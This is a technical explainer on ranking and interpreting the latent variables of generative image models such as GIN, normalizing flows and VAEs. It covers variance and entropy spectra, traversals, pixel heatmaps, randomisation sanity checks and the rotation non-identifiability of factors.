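Rescaling by cᵢ raises the second term by log cᵢ and lowers the third by the same amount, so the score does not change. In the table, variable 1 has an entropy of 2.52 and variable 2 has −3.19, both before and after rescaling. For PCA, the score reduces to ½(1 + log 2π) plus half the logarithm of the eigenvalue, so it still ranks components by variance.

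The calculation also takes little compute. Galperin and Köthe needed about ten seconds on one graphics card to compute the Jacobians and entropies for 1,000 MNIST-sized images, and found that averaging over 100 to 1,000 latent vectors was accurate enough.

They trained a GIN on EMNIST, averaged each latent variable's variance over the ten digits and sorted the variables by this average. The spectrum flattened after about 20 variables, which reproduced this part of the 2020 result. When they sorted the same variables by manifold entropy instead, the spectrum declined gradually. The two scores were only weakly related, and some variables with negligible variance caused meaningful changes in the digits.

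The variables with negligible variance are the strongest evidence against the original ranking, because the rescaling argument allows for such variables. The gradual decline is harder to interpret. Galperin and Köthe consider it more reasonable than a knee, partly because PCA also gives a gradual curve. But a linear method is unlikely to show a knee on curved data even if a few factors dominate, so PCA's gradual curve is weak evidence that handwriting has no small set of dominant factors. A decoder-based spectrum can also be misleadingly flat, for a different reason.

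### Flat spectra from mixed variables

The four handwritten zeros, with variances of 9 for size and 1 for elongation, show how this happens. A linear flow that follows PCA has a Jacobian column of length 3 along size and one of length 1 along elongation. A flow with the columns (2, 1) and (1, 2) generates the same Gaussian distribution, in which the heights have variance 2² + 1² = 5, the widths have variance 1² + 2² = 5, and the covariance is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. But both of its columns have length √5, about 2.24, so its spectrum is flat, and each of its latent variables is a blend of size and elongation. Both flows have the same likelihood, so maximum likelihood, the usual way of training a flow, gives no basis for choosing between them.

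Galperin and Köthe demonstrated the effect on a torus with ten dimensions. They built the data from ten circles, each with an angle and a radius, which gave 20 coordinates. Across the ten circles, the standard deviations of the angles fell from 0.44 to 0.10 radians and those of the radii from 0.05 to 0.01, so a correct spectrum would show ten higher values followed by ten lower ones. They also rotated the data randomly before training so that a flow could not line up with the circles by chance.

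In one experiment, two identical flows were trained with different objectives. The one trained by maximum likelihood alone had an almost flat spectrum that did not match the true values. The other had an added penalty on Jacobian columns that are not at right angles, the same quantity that entropy-ordered flows penalize, and its spectrum matched the true one exactly. A spectrum can therefore be flat even when the data has dominant factors. The GIN retest differs because GIN has digit labels and a separate Gaussian for each digit, but mixing could still partly explain the gradual decline in its spectrum.

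An average score can hide the fact that a variable matters greatly for some data points and hardly at all for others, even when a flow is trained with the right-angle penalty. In another test, Galperin and Köthe trained three flows on the "two moons", two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. All three fitted the points equally well. The flow trained by maximum likelihood alone thoroughly mixed the two variables. The flow with the right-angle penalty separated them, but one variable ran along the upper crescent and across the lower one, and the other did the opposite, so their entropies were about the same when averaged over both crescents. Only the flow trained with a reconstruction loss had one variable that ran along both crescents and another that carried the noise across them.

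### Knees that training puts there

The reconstruction loss that helped with the crescents can also create a knee at a position the researcher chooses. For EMNIST, Galperin and Köthe chose the number of core variables in advance. For each image, they computed the latent vector, set all variables outside the core to zero, decoded the result and penalized the squared difference from the original. This pushes as much of the image as possible into the core. They trained flows with 10, 20 and 100 core variables, and each time the knee appeared after the chosen number.

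The images were the same each time, so at most one of these knees could mark the dimension of handwriting. Galperin and Köthe list this among the limitations of their score. The score correctly describes where a model's information is stored, but that information may be spread over an arbitrary number of latent variables. GIN has no such loss, and nobody placed its knee on purpose. Still, the experiment means that a sharp knee is not evidence of a natural border until we know what in the training could have produced it.

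In a β-VAE, which multiplies a VAE's KL penalty by a weight β, whether a latent variable is worth keeping depends on β. Suppose that a variable improves the reconstruction by 6 nats and adds 2 nats of KL divergence. With β = 1 it is worth keeping, but with β = 4 the penalty rises to 8 nats and the model does better without it. Galperin and Köthe trained β-VAEs with 100 latent variables on EMNIST and varied β from 0.01 to 100. Each useful model had a very sharp knee in its manifold entropies. As β rose, the knee moved to the left and the variables before it gained entropy, because the model packed its information into fewer variables. Above a β of about 20, all the entropies were vanishingly small and the models no longer generated anything useful.

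For a decoder with Gaussian noise of fixed variance, raising β amounts to assuming noisier images. The knee then separates variation that exceeds the assumed noise from variation that does not. This is legitimate to measure, but whoever sets β chooses the threshold. A higher β also did not make the variables noticeably more independent of one another.

The network's architecture also affects the spectrum. Galperin and Köthe used maximum likelihood to train a conventional flow and a wavelet flow, which first splits each image into a coarse version and successively finer details. In the wavelet flow, most of the information was in the 49 latent variables for the coarse version, and much less was in the 735 for the details. This makes sense for digits, which consist of a few broad strokes. The columns of the wavelet flow's Jacobian were also closer to orthogonal, with a total penalty of about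 0.5 instead of 1.9, although neither flow was trained to reduce this penalty. A suitable architecture can thus make a spectrum more informative, but the wavelet transform determines the number 49, so it is not a count of factors.

### Ranking by information

GIN's own theory does not define an informative variable by its standard deviation. In the proofs of Sorrenson and colleagues, a latent variable counts as noise if its distribution is the same for every value of the conditioning variable, which for EMNIST is the digit label. A score that follows this definition more closely is the mutual information between the latent variable and the label:

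I(zᵢ; u) = H(zᵢ) − average over digits u of H(zᵢ | u).

Here H(zᵢ) is the entropy of the variable over all images, and H(zᵢ | u) is its entropy among images of digit u. The difference measures how much knowing the digit narrows down the variable. It is zero if the variable has the same distribution for all ten digits. It reaches its maximum of log 10, or about 2.3 nats, if the ten distributions do not overlap and the digits are equally common. Rescaling the variable adds the same amount to both entropies, so the difference does not change. The rescaling that reverses GIN's spectrum therefore has no effect on this spectrum.

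The score can understate how much a factor such as slant affects the image. If people leaned all ten digits to the same degree, slant would contain no information about the label, so its score would be zero and the theory would class it as noise, although it visibly changes every image. In real handwriting the digits probably do not lean in quite the same way, but slant could still rank below a faint variable that happens to distinguish fours from nines. Mutual information with the label is a good guide to which variables the theory applies to, but a poor guide to which ones shape the image. Discussions of GIN call both kinds of variable "informative", although they may not be the same variables.

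*A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability* (2022) applies the same score to physical quantities instead of image labels, to find which latent variables of a trained model relate to which quantities. It also warns that estimating mutual information from samples is a long-standing problem, because it requires knowing the joint distribution of the two quantities or estimating it accurately. This is a minor problem for GIN, which models each latent variable as a one-dimensional Gaussian for each digit, but a more serious one when the conditioning variable is continuous.

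Another possible measure is the mutual information between a latent variable and the whole image, which Do and Tran propose under the name "informativeness" in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2019). It can't rank the latent variables of a flow, because they are continuous and the image determines each one exactly, which makes the mutual information infinite for all of them. The noisy encoder of a VAE gives finite values. For example, if a variable's mean follows a standard Gaussian across the images and the encoder adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variable contains about 2.3 nats of information about the image.

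Galperin and Köthe object that such a score describes how images are mapped to latent variables, not how those variables affect images. The figure of 2.3 nats would be the same if the decoder ignored the variable. The KL penalty should make that rare in a well-trained VAE. Indeed, the moving knee in the β-VAEs agrees with what Do and Tran found with their score. The objection is strongest for models such as GIN, whose training does not tie the scale of a latent variable to its effect on images.

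### Distributions that GIN cannot represent

Volume preservation can also limit how well GIN fits the data. Draxler, Wahl and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows*, proved that volume-preserving flows cannot approximate every distribution, however large the network.

They first divide the latent space and the data space into small cells of equal volume. A volume-preserving flow can rearrange the cells but cannot change how much probability each one holds. Suppose there are three cells, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in latent space and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 in the data. The flow fits the data best when it maps the most probable latent cell to the most probable data cell, the second to the second, and so on. The model then assigns 0.5 to a region that should have 0.6, and 0.3 to one that should have 0.2. The KL divergence between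 the data and the model, which maximum likelihood training minimizes, cannot fall below 0.6 · log(0.6/0.5) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.3) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.2), or about 0.03 nats.

Draxler and colleagues extend this to continuous distributions and construct an example for which the divergence stays above a fixed positive value, even if the flow can multiply all volumes by the same constant. They also calculate the best distribution that a volume-preserving flow can reach with a standard Gaussian in latent space. When they trained such a flow on data with two peaks, it came very close to that imperfect optimum. A flow without the restriction did not have this problem.

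GIN uses a mixture of ten Gaussians, one for each digit, so the result for a single Gaussian applies to each digit separately but not to the digits as a whole. The sevens, for example, have one Gaussian with independent variables. Shifting and rescaling turns it into a standard Gaussian and changes all volumes by the same factor. Draxler and colleagues also prove that a smooth volume-preserving flow has as many peaks in data space as in latent space, so GIN's distribution of sevens can have only one peak.

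This may explain why Sorrenson and colleagues saw no crossbars on the sevens that GIN generated, although about 5% of the sevens in EMNIST have one. If sevens with crossbars form their own cluster, they need a second peak. They could also be missing because they are rare. Sorrenson and colleagues suggest labelling the two kinds of seven separately, which would help in either case because sevens with crossbars would get their own Gaussian.

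Draxler and colleagues propose a more general repair. They describe a latent vector by its direction and its distance from the origin, and replace the fixed distribution of distances with a learned one. In the three-cell example, this amounts to changing the latent probabilities to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which makes the match perfect. For a flow with a standard Gaussian, one can do this after training, because the best arrangement of the cells stays the same. They also suggest a latent distribution with several learned peaks to handle data with several peaks, but leave the implementation of both ideas to future work.

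The repair would give the model better densities, but it would not show which latent variables matter. If the flow is unchanged, every latent variable still does what it did before, and the scales are still arbitrary. A poor fit also does not necessarily ruin the variables. In the artificial test of Sorrenson and colleagues, the network that scrambled the data did not preserve volume, but GIN still recovered the two informative variables. The misfit does undermine the theoretical guarantee, which assumes that the model reproduces the data distribution exactly.

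### The choice of 22

Sorrenson and colleagues varied each latent variable from two standard deviations below its mean to two above. They put the cut-off at 22 because they saw no change in the digits when they varied the variables after that.

The visual test is sounder than the ranking because it measures each variable in units of its own standard deviation. In the table of rescaled variables, changing variable 1 by two standard deviations moves the image by 6 both before and after the rescaling, so a viewer would see the same row of digits. The ranking only determines the order in which the viewer looks at the rows.

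Galperin and Köthe found meaningful effects from variables with negligible variance, which is puzzling because Sorrenson and colleagues saw no effect beyond the 22nd variable. The two groups examined separately trained networks, and the loss does not fix the scale of each variable, so a variable near the top of one spectrum may be far down in the other. Manifold entropy may also register changes too faint to see.

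Averaging over digits can also put a variable low in the list. One of the 22 affects only the lower right stroke of the 2. Suppose such a variable has a standard deviation of 1 for twos and 0.1 for the other nine digits. Its average variance is (1 + 9 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.109, or a standard deviation of 0.33. It would rank below a variable with a standard deviation of 0.4 for every digit, even though it matters far more for twos. Variables that affect only a rare style of a single digit would rank even lower.

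The abstract of the 2020 paper reports "exactly 22 informative latent variables". The evidence supports only the weaker claim that at least 22 latent variables in one trained GIN visibly change the digits. Those 22 passed a test that does not depend on their scale. The retest gives no reason to doubt them, but it does give reason to doubt that the other 762 are all noise.

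## What does each variable change, and where in the image?

To find out what their latent variables do, Sorrenson and colleagues looked at conditional traversals and pixel-difference heatmaps.

### Making a traversal and a heatmap

To see what variable 3 does to a seven, for example, one proceeds as follows:

1. Fix the digit label u at 7.
2. Set each of the 784 latent variables to its mean for sevens, μⱼ(7).
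3. Change variable 3 to μ₃(7) + t · σ₃(7), starting with t = −2.
4. Run the latent vector through the decoder and keep the image.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with larger values of t, up to t = 2, and place the images side by side.

Sorrenson and colleagues did this for all ten digits and stacked the rows, so one picture shows a variable's effect on every digit. About 95% of a Gaussian lies within two standard deviations of its mean, so each row covers nearly all of the variable's usual range.

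For the heatmap, they compared the images at t = −1 and t = +1 and took the absolute difference at each pixel k:

Dₖ = |xₖ(t = +1) − xₖ(t = −1)|.

A pixel gets the value 0.7 whether it brightens from 0.2 to 0.9 or darkens from 0.9 to 0.2. If the decoder is nearly linear over this range, Dₖ is about 2σᵢ · |Jₖᵢ|, where Jₖᵢ is the entry for pixel k in column i of the Jacobian. The heatmap then shows the absolute values of that column, scaled by 2σᵢ. Manifold entropy reduces the same column to its length, which measures how strong the effect is but not where in the image it occurs.

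### The variables in handwritten digits

The eight global variables change the width of the upper half of the digit (variable 1), its slant (2), its height (3), how much it bends through the centre (4), the line thickness (5), the slant of the vertical bar in 4, 7 and 9 (6), the height of the horizontal bar (7) and the width of the lower half (8). The local variables leave most of the image alone, and some have no effect on digits that lack the relevant feature. They include the following:

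| Part of the digit | Effect (number of the variable) |
|---|---|
| Loops | Openness of the lower loop (10), shape of the top of the lower loop (14), thickness of the upper loop (21) |
| Outer parts | Extension to the left at mid-height (9), to the upper right (12 and 19) and to the upper left (22) |
| Middle | Shape of curves at centre right (11), angle of horizontal strokes (15) |
| Strokes of particular digits | Upper left stroke of 2, 3 and 7 (13), lower right stroke of 2 (16), upper left stroke of 4 (17), curvature of the vertical stroke of 4 (20) |

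Sorrenson and colleagues also show the rows for variables 23 and 24, which they label "no effect".

This list is more detailed than usual. According to Sorrenson and colleagues, earlier experiments on MNIST mostly found slant, line thickness and a single width. They consider two widths sensible because the halves of a digit can vary separately. Height did not usually appear, perhaps because it is too subtle or because it varies too little in the smaller MNIST dataset.

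Some of the labels are less clear-cut than the count suggests. Variable 6 counts as global although its label mentions only three digits. Variables 12 and 19 have almost the same description. They may differ in a way that is hard to put into words, or GIN may have split one true factor in two, as it sometimes did in the artificial test. "Height" can mean at most height relative to width, not the height of the digit as written on the form, because each EMNIST digit was scaled by its longer side.

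Sorrenson and colleagues acknowledge that both width variables are somewhat entangled with slant, and that the global variables in general are not completely separate. For example, if the top of a digit extends from pixel column 10 to column 18, a latent variable might move the right edge to column 20 while the left edge stays put. The top widens from 8 columns to 10, but its centre also moves from 14 to 15, so the digit leans a little further to the right. "Upper width" is a fair name for this variable if the viewer finds the widening more striking than the change in slant.

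### Sevens without crossbars

GIN's sevens lack crossbars, although about 5% of the sevens in the training set (roughly 1,200 of 24,000) have one. If the model had reproduced this share, the chance of drawing 100 random sevens without a crossbar would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

The traversals contain only images that the decoder produces, so they cannot show a factor that is missing from those images. Noticing that the crossbars are missing requires comparing generated sevens with real ones.

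GIN still encodes the crossbars, though. The network is invertible, so every real seven with a crossbar has a latent vector from which the decoder reconstructs it exactly. The information must therefore be in the 784 variables, at values or in combinations that random sampling almost never produces. If a crossbar appears only when several variables change together, a traversal that changes one at a time will not show it. A VAE isn't invertible, so it could lose such a feature completely.

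### What a heatmap leaves out

Consider one row of eight pixels that crosses a vertical bar, with 1 for ink and 0 for background:

| Change | Before | After | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bar moves right | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 |
| The bar moves left | 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 |
| The bar widens | 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 |

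The heatmap is bright at the bar's two edges and dark in between whether the bar moves or widens, so it can't distinguish the two. Keeping the signs of the changes would help, because a move to the right gives −1 at the left edge and +1 at the right edge, a move to the left gives the reverse, and widening gives +1 at both. Even a signed map would not show what caused the change, since a stroke can be thick because the pen was broad or because the writer pressed hard.

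A heatmap made from two images can also miss changes that happen between them. If a bar one pixel wide is at pixel 3 when t = −1, at pixel 4 when t = 0 and at pixel 5 when t = +1, a heatmap comparing the first and last images marks pixels 3 and 5 but not pixel 4, which the bar also crossed. For large effects, it is therefore safer to read a heatmap next to its traversal.

In *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, Brocki and Chung (2019) worked in the opposite direction, from the image to the latent variables. They trained a VAE with 400 latent variables on photographs of faces. To get a "concept vector" for an attribute such as a smile, they averaged the latent vectors of images with the attribute and subtracted the average for images without it. An image's score for the concept is the dot product of its latent vector with the concept vector, and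 the map shows how sensitive that score is to each pixel.

To test the maps, Brocki and Chung pasted a blue or a black square into half of the images. For both colours, the scores separated images with the square well from those without it. The map clearly highlighted the blue square, but only parts of the black square's edges. The model had evidently detected the black square, so the fault lay in how the map was calculated. The maps also failed to highlight dark eyeglasses, while the one for "wearing hat" highlighted bright teeth. A pixel-difference heatmap does not have this weakness, because adding a black square to a bright face changes the pixels a great deal.

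### Starting points and combinations

A traversal shows the effect of a variable at one place in latent space, and the effect may be different elsewhere. A dataset called Sinelines gives a clear example. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, built it from curves of the form

x(t) = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅),

where t is time and the five factors are slope, intercept, amplitude, frequency and phase. If the amplitude z₃ is close to zero, the curve is almost a straight line, and changing the frequency z₄ has no visible effect. Someone who saw only that traversal would take frequency for noise, although it is one of the five true factors.

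The same could happen with GIN. The label "no effect" for variables 23 and 24 applies to digits with every other variable at its mean. A variable that matters only for unusually open fours, for example, would appear to have no effect on those digits. Galperin and Köthe averaged their score over many latent vectors, which may be one reason they found variables that changed the digits despite having negligible variance.

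The class mean is also an unusual place to start. If the 22 variables are independent Gaussians, a typical digit's squared deviations from the mean, in units of variance, add up to about 22. The digit is therefore about √22, or 4.7, standard deviations from the mean, whereas a traversal never goes beyond 2. The chance that a random digit lies within 2 is about 8 in a million, so a training set of 240,000 should contain only about two such images. The rows therefore show digits closer to the mean than almost any real one, and further traversals from real images are needed to find out whether a variable has the same effect on typical digits.

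*Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025) uses real camera images of a robot arm. Some of its traversals jump: in one, a cube is either on the table or in the gripper, with nothing in between. The paper suggests that the cause may be the discrete latent space or the training objective, which could favour the moments before and after the robot picks up the cube. The label "height of the cube" would be wrong for this variable, even though it fits both ends of the traversal.

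Moving one variable at a time also leaves most combinations unseen. *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation* placed a generated face at the centre of a grid and varied one latent direction horizontally and another vertically. In one layer of StyleGAN2, the images in the corners, where both directions had changed a lot, collapsed or contained unnatural distortions. In a different layer, the same method gave decent images throughout. The central row or column, where only one direction changes, would not have revealed the failures in the corners.

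A traversal of GIN's variable 1 shows that the decoder can draw a digit with a wide top and an average bottom, but whether people write such digits has to be checked in the data. Moving one variable at a time can also miss a factor that lies along a direction between the latent axes. Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2025) address this in *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* by searching for the directions first.

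A traversal also requires choosing how far to move the variable. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025) found that some latent variables of its VAEs had standard deviations far below one, so it replaced the usual range of −3 to 3 with 1.5 times the smallest and largest values in a batch of 128 images. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) moves each variable between its extremes in the whole dataset and keeps the others at zero. For photographs of lemons, one variable ran from −3.75 to 3.64 and changed the zoom level. A wide range makes weak effects visible, but it also gives the decoder values that were rare or absent in training.

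### Which rows appear in print

*Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective* (2024) states the usual rule for reading a traversal: a good latent variable changes only one meaningful factor, and a variable that changes several is entangled. The rule is easy to apply when a dataset has known factors. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) shows traversals for Shapes3D in which one row changes only the viewing angle while another changes various attributes at once, and it says that the second kind has not been disentangled.

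Papers often show only a selection of traversals. The paper on prompt adherence prints "some of the more meaningful traversals we could find" from all its VAEs. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025), which studies images of galaxies, shows only the six most sensitive of ten latent variables, for lack of space. Both papers acknowledge the selection, but we can't infer from it what share of a model's variables is readable. Sorrenson and colleagues did better. Their main text shows a few variables, and an appendix shows the first 24 for all ten digits. They omit the remaining 760, so readers have to rely on their statement that variables after the 22nd have no visible effect.

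Inspecting the traversals of every latent variable can reveal failures that a numerical score misses. *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) trained several VAEs on simple shapes with five true factors: horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape. All of the VAEs scored nearly perfectly on a standard measure of disentanglement. But in the traversals, usually only two of the five latent variables looked well learnt, and even those might have been entangled.

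### Can people use the variables?

A viewer who gives a variable a name may still not understand what it does. Ross and colleagues tested understanding by giving each participant a starting image, a target image and one slider per latent variable, and asking them to move the sliders to make the starting image match the target. Participants had to reach 90% agreement for artificial data and 75% for MNIST, and could skip a question after 30 and 45 seconds respectively.

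The artificial data were Sinelines and dSprites, both with five known factors. Fifteen people recruited online did the task for each dataset, with three different models. In the "ground truth" model, each slider controlled one true factor. The other two were a VAE and an ordinary autoencoder, whose latent variables were heavily entangled. The average share of questions that people solved was:

| Dataset | Ground truth | VAE | Autoencoder |
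|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 75% | 51% | 15% |
| Sinelines | 83% | 63% | 34% |

Ross and colleagues compared this with a task based on static pictures. Participants judged whether one latent variable was low, medium or high in an image. The screen also showed either traversals, with five rows of seven images, or groups of example images for each level. With either kind of picture, the task did not clearly separate the models. On Sinelines, people who saw the example groups were right more often for the autoencoder than for the ground truth (81% against 65%). Participants who thought aloud said they matched pictures by eye, without working out what the variable meant.

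In the static task, people found it hard to judge a shape's horizontal position in a row of images, where the shape and the sequence both move sideways, but they judged vertical position almost perfectly. They did little better than guessing on rotation, because a full turn brings the shape back to where it started. The difficulty with horizontal position may matter for GIN, since its traversals also run from left to right and variables such as slant and width move strokes sideways.

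On MNIST, 15 people tried each model, and each model had five latent variables. Participants solved 38% of the questions with an autoencoder, 40% with a VAE, 51% with InfoGAN (a GAN trained to have interpretable latent variables) and 62% with a β-TCVAE, which penalises dependence between latent variables. They did best, at 73%, with a version of the β-TCVAE that had a separate control for the digit. This is encouraging for GIN, which also separates the digit from the style. However, Ross and colleagues did not test GIN, and they warn that tens or hundreds of sliders may overwhelm people.

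In a smaller study, ten students could type in names for the sliders. They largely agreed on one slider of the best model, naming it "rotation", "rotate" or "LR skew". For another, the names included "up", "widthish" and "paint white". Nobody has reported a similar comparison for GIN's 22 variables, so we don't know how many of the catalogue's labels a second viewer would choose.

The MNIST numbers need some caution because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who solved none of the seven questions, which probably makes the most difficult models look easier to use than they are. Eight of the ten students also remarked that the agreement score did not match their sense of how similar two digits looked. The task measures whether people can learn to control a model, which does not establish that its dimensions are the true factors. Sliders for height and width would be easy to use even if the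 true factors were size and elongation. *LatentGandr* (2026) uses a similar reconstruction task to compare two interfaces for exploring image generators, and records the number of interactions, the time taken and the final distance from the target.

### Random networks as a control

A picture can look like a good explanation even if it has little to do with what the model has learnt. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly matter for an image classifier's decision. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until these networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set, and compared their maps with those of networks trained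 on the correct labels.

Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests, as they should. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps with random weights as with trained ones. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training.

Adebayo and colleagues found mixed results for two other methods, integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input. After they randomised many layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the maps stayed similar to the originals when compared by absolute value. With the signs included, the correlation dropped to zero almost immediately. The input's shape was especially visible on MNIST, where the background is zero, so the digit dominates any map that multiplies by the input. GIN's heatmaps also use absolute values and show digits, so a plausible outline is weak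 evidence that the map has captured what a variable does.

The test cannot be applied to traversals unchanged, because a decoder with random weights would not draw digits, so almost any trained model would pass. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) compared traversals that included some from a randomly initialised encoder, and these were unsurprisingly the least informative. Shuffling the digit labels before training GIN would be a harder test. The network could still learn to draw digits, but the labels would no longer carry the information its theory relies on. If the traversals still showed slant and line thickness, the fact that they were readable would not be evidence for the theory.

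A map can pass a randomisation test without being correct. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* (2022) shows that uninformative maps can easily score high, because the test rewards any map that changes a lot. It also shows that channels with large activations tend to keep their influence after the layers above them are randomised, so even a good map should change only partly. The paper concludes that the test is unsuitable for ranking methods. Researchers still use it as a basic check, for object detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) and for a transformer that classifies images in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

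### Scores computed from traversals

In *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) calculate how much each latent variable changes each pixel, rather than relying on a viewer's judgement. They encode an image, move one latent variable through up to 1,000 values and hold the others at values drawn from the encoder's distribution for that image. They then compute the variance of each output pixel along the traversal and average it over many images to produce a heatmap for each latent variable. They train each model several times, match latent variables with similar heatmaps across the runs and average the matched heatmaps.

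This avoids some of the problems of GIN's heatmaps. The average covers many starting points (1,000 images for MNIST), and the variance also reflects changes in the middle of a traversal. When the thin bar moves from pixel 3 to pixel 5, each of the three pixels contains ink in one image out of three, so all three have the same variance. But the variance still doesn't show the direction of the change, and it still depends on the range of the traversal. For a nearly linear decoder, moving a variable between −a and a gives a variance of about a²/3 times the squared Jacobian entry, so doubling the range quadruples the values. Lang and colleagues used a range from −2 to 2 for MNIST and one unit on either side of the encoder's mean for photographs of faces.

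Lang and colleagues' VAE for MNIST, called bfVAE, had seven informative latent variables. One changed a slanted 1 into a 3 and then altered the slant and curvature of the 3. Another moved between 2, 3 and 8. Lang and colleagues consider these patterns interpretable, but by the usual rule such variables are entangled, since they change both the digit and its style. A conditional traversal can't show such a change of digit because it keeps the label fixed.

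To summarise all the heatmaps in one number, Lang and colleagues define the latent space separation index (LSSI). Let Aₖ be the heatmap of latent variable k, written as a list of pixel values, and let ‖·‖ be the sum of the absolute values in a list. Then

LSSI = c₁ · c₂ · Σ ‖Aₖ − Aⱼ‖ / Σ (‖Aₖ‖ + ‖Aⱼ‖),

where both sums run over all pairs of latent variables. The fraction is one if no two heatmaps overlap and zero if all are identical. The factor c₁ is the share of pixels on which at least one variable has a strong effect. The factor c₂ is high if the effects are spread evenly over the informative variables and low if one or two variables dominate.

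The index can be computed without knowing the true factors, but it treats factors as separate only to the extent that they affect different parts of the image. If a model has one latent variable for the position of the bar and another for its width, it has found two distinct factors, but its LSSI is zero because both variables produce the same heatmap. Slant and line thickness in handwriting also affect many of the same pixels, so a model that recovered them perfectly would score lower because of this overlap. The index is better suited to tables, where each factor may affect its own set of columns.

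Lang and colleagues tested the index on two artificial tables with four and six true factors, and report that it rises and falls consistently with two established measures that do use the true factors. On both tables, bfVAE was best or tied for best on all the measures, including the version of the index meant for known factors. The rankings of the other models match less closely. On the smaller table, for example, a β-VAE had by far the lowest value on that version of the index, 0.41, but came third of six on one of the established measures, with 0.89.

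On MNIST, bfVAE had roughly twice the LSSI of its nearest rival. The published values of c₁ and c₂ make it possible to work out the fraction that measures how little the heatmaps overlap:

| Model | LSSI | c₁ | c₂ | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfVAE | 0.184 | 0.453 | 0.555 | 0.73 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.095 | 0.415 | 0.302 | 0.76 |
| FactorVAE | 0.089 | 0.406 | 0.292 | 0.75 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.088 | 0.365 | 0.982 | 0.25 |
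| Ordinary VAE | 0.078 | 0.411 | 0.260 | 0.73 |
| β-VAE | 0.053 | 0.258 | 0.724 | 0.28 |

bfVAE's heatmaps overlap about as much as an ordinary VAE's. Its lead comes almost entirely from c₂, which means it spreads its effects more evenly over its latent variables.

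## Why can two models fit the same data and disagree about the factors?

Two models can generate the same images with the same probabilities even though their latent variables do quite different things. In that case, no amount of data can distinguish the models. The simplest way to build such a pair is to rotate the latent space.

### Rotating a Gaussian

Suppose a model draws two latent variables, z₁ and z₂, independently from a standard Gaussian. The first controls the slant of a digit and the second its line thickness. We now turn the axes by 45 degrees and describe each digit by two new variables:

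w₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

w₂ = (z₂ − z₁) / √2

Each new variable has variance (1 + 1) / 2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1) / 2 = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so w₁ and w₂ also follow a standard Gaussian.

A second model can therefore draw w₁ and w₂ from a standard Gaussian, turn them back into z₁ and z₂, and apply the first model's decoder. It generates the same digits as the first model, equally often. But both new variables are entangled, because raising w₁ by 1 raises slant and thickness by 0.71 each, while raising w₂ by 1 raises thickness by 0.71 and lowers slant by 0.71. This is a rotation of 45 degrees, and rotating by any other angle also leaves the distribution of digits unchanged, so there are infinitely many such models. The two linear flows for the handwritten zeros, one with Jacobian columns of lengths 3 and 1 and the other with columns of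 equal length, differ by this same 45-degree rotation.

Statisticians knew this problem as "factor rotation" long before deep learning. It arises in classical factor analysis, which explains measurements as linear mixtures of Gaussian factors. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that a Gaussian distribution of n measurements has, apart from its means, only n(n + 1)/2 variances and covariances, but the matrix that mixes n factors has n² entries. With two measurements, three known numbers would have to determine four unknown ones.

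### A trained flow with its factors off the axes

This happened in a flow that preceded GIN. In *Guided Image Generation with Conditional Invertible Neural Networks*, Ardizzone, Lüth and colleagues (2019) trained a flow of 24 coupling blocks on MNIST. They fed the digit label into every block and used the same standard Gaussian in latent space for all ten digits, so training did not favor aligning a factor with an axis.

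The flow learned factors that all digits share. When Ardizzone and colleagues kept a latent vector fixed and changed the label, they got a different digit in the same style. But to find width, thickness and slant, they had to run PCA on the latent vectors of the test images and search by hand among combinations of the first four components. Traversing each latent variable in turn would probably have shown mixtures of these factors.

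Sorrenson and colleagues explain the difference from GIN by where the label enters. In GIN, the label sets the means and standard deviations of the latent variables, but is not an input to the network. If two latent variables have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 for sevens, rotating them by 45 degrees gives them a covariance of about −1.9, which GIN's independent Gaussians cannot represent. Rescaling the variables to equal variance before rotating them avoids this covariance for every digit only if the ratio of their variances is the same for every digit. Labels therefore rule out such rotations only if they change the distribution of the latent variables.

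### Twisting without changing the distribution

If the decoder is linear, it helps if the factors are not Gaussian. Two independent uniform variables fill a square, and rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond. At the diamond's right-hand corner, the first rotated variable is at its maximum and the second can only be zero, so the two are no longer independent. Linear independent component analysis (ICA), a method for finding the independent variables behind a mixture, can therefore recover the factors up to order and scale as long as at most one is Gaussian.

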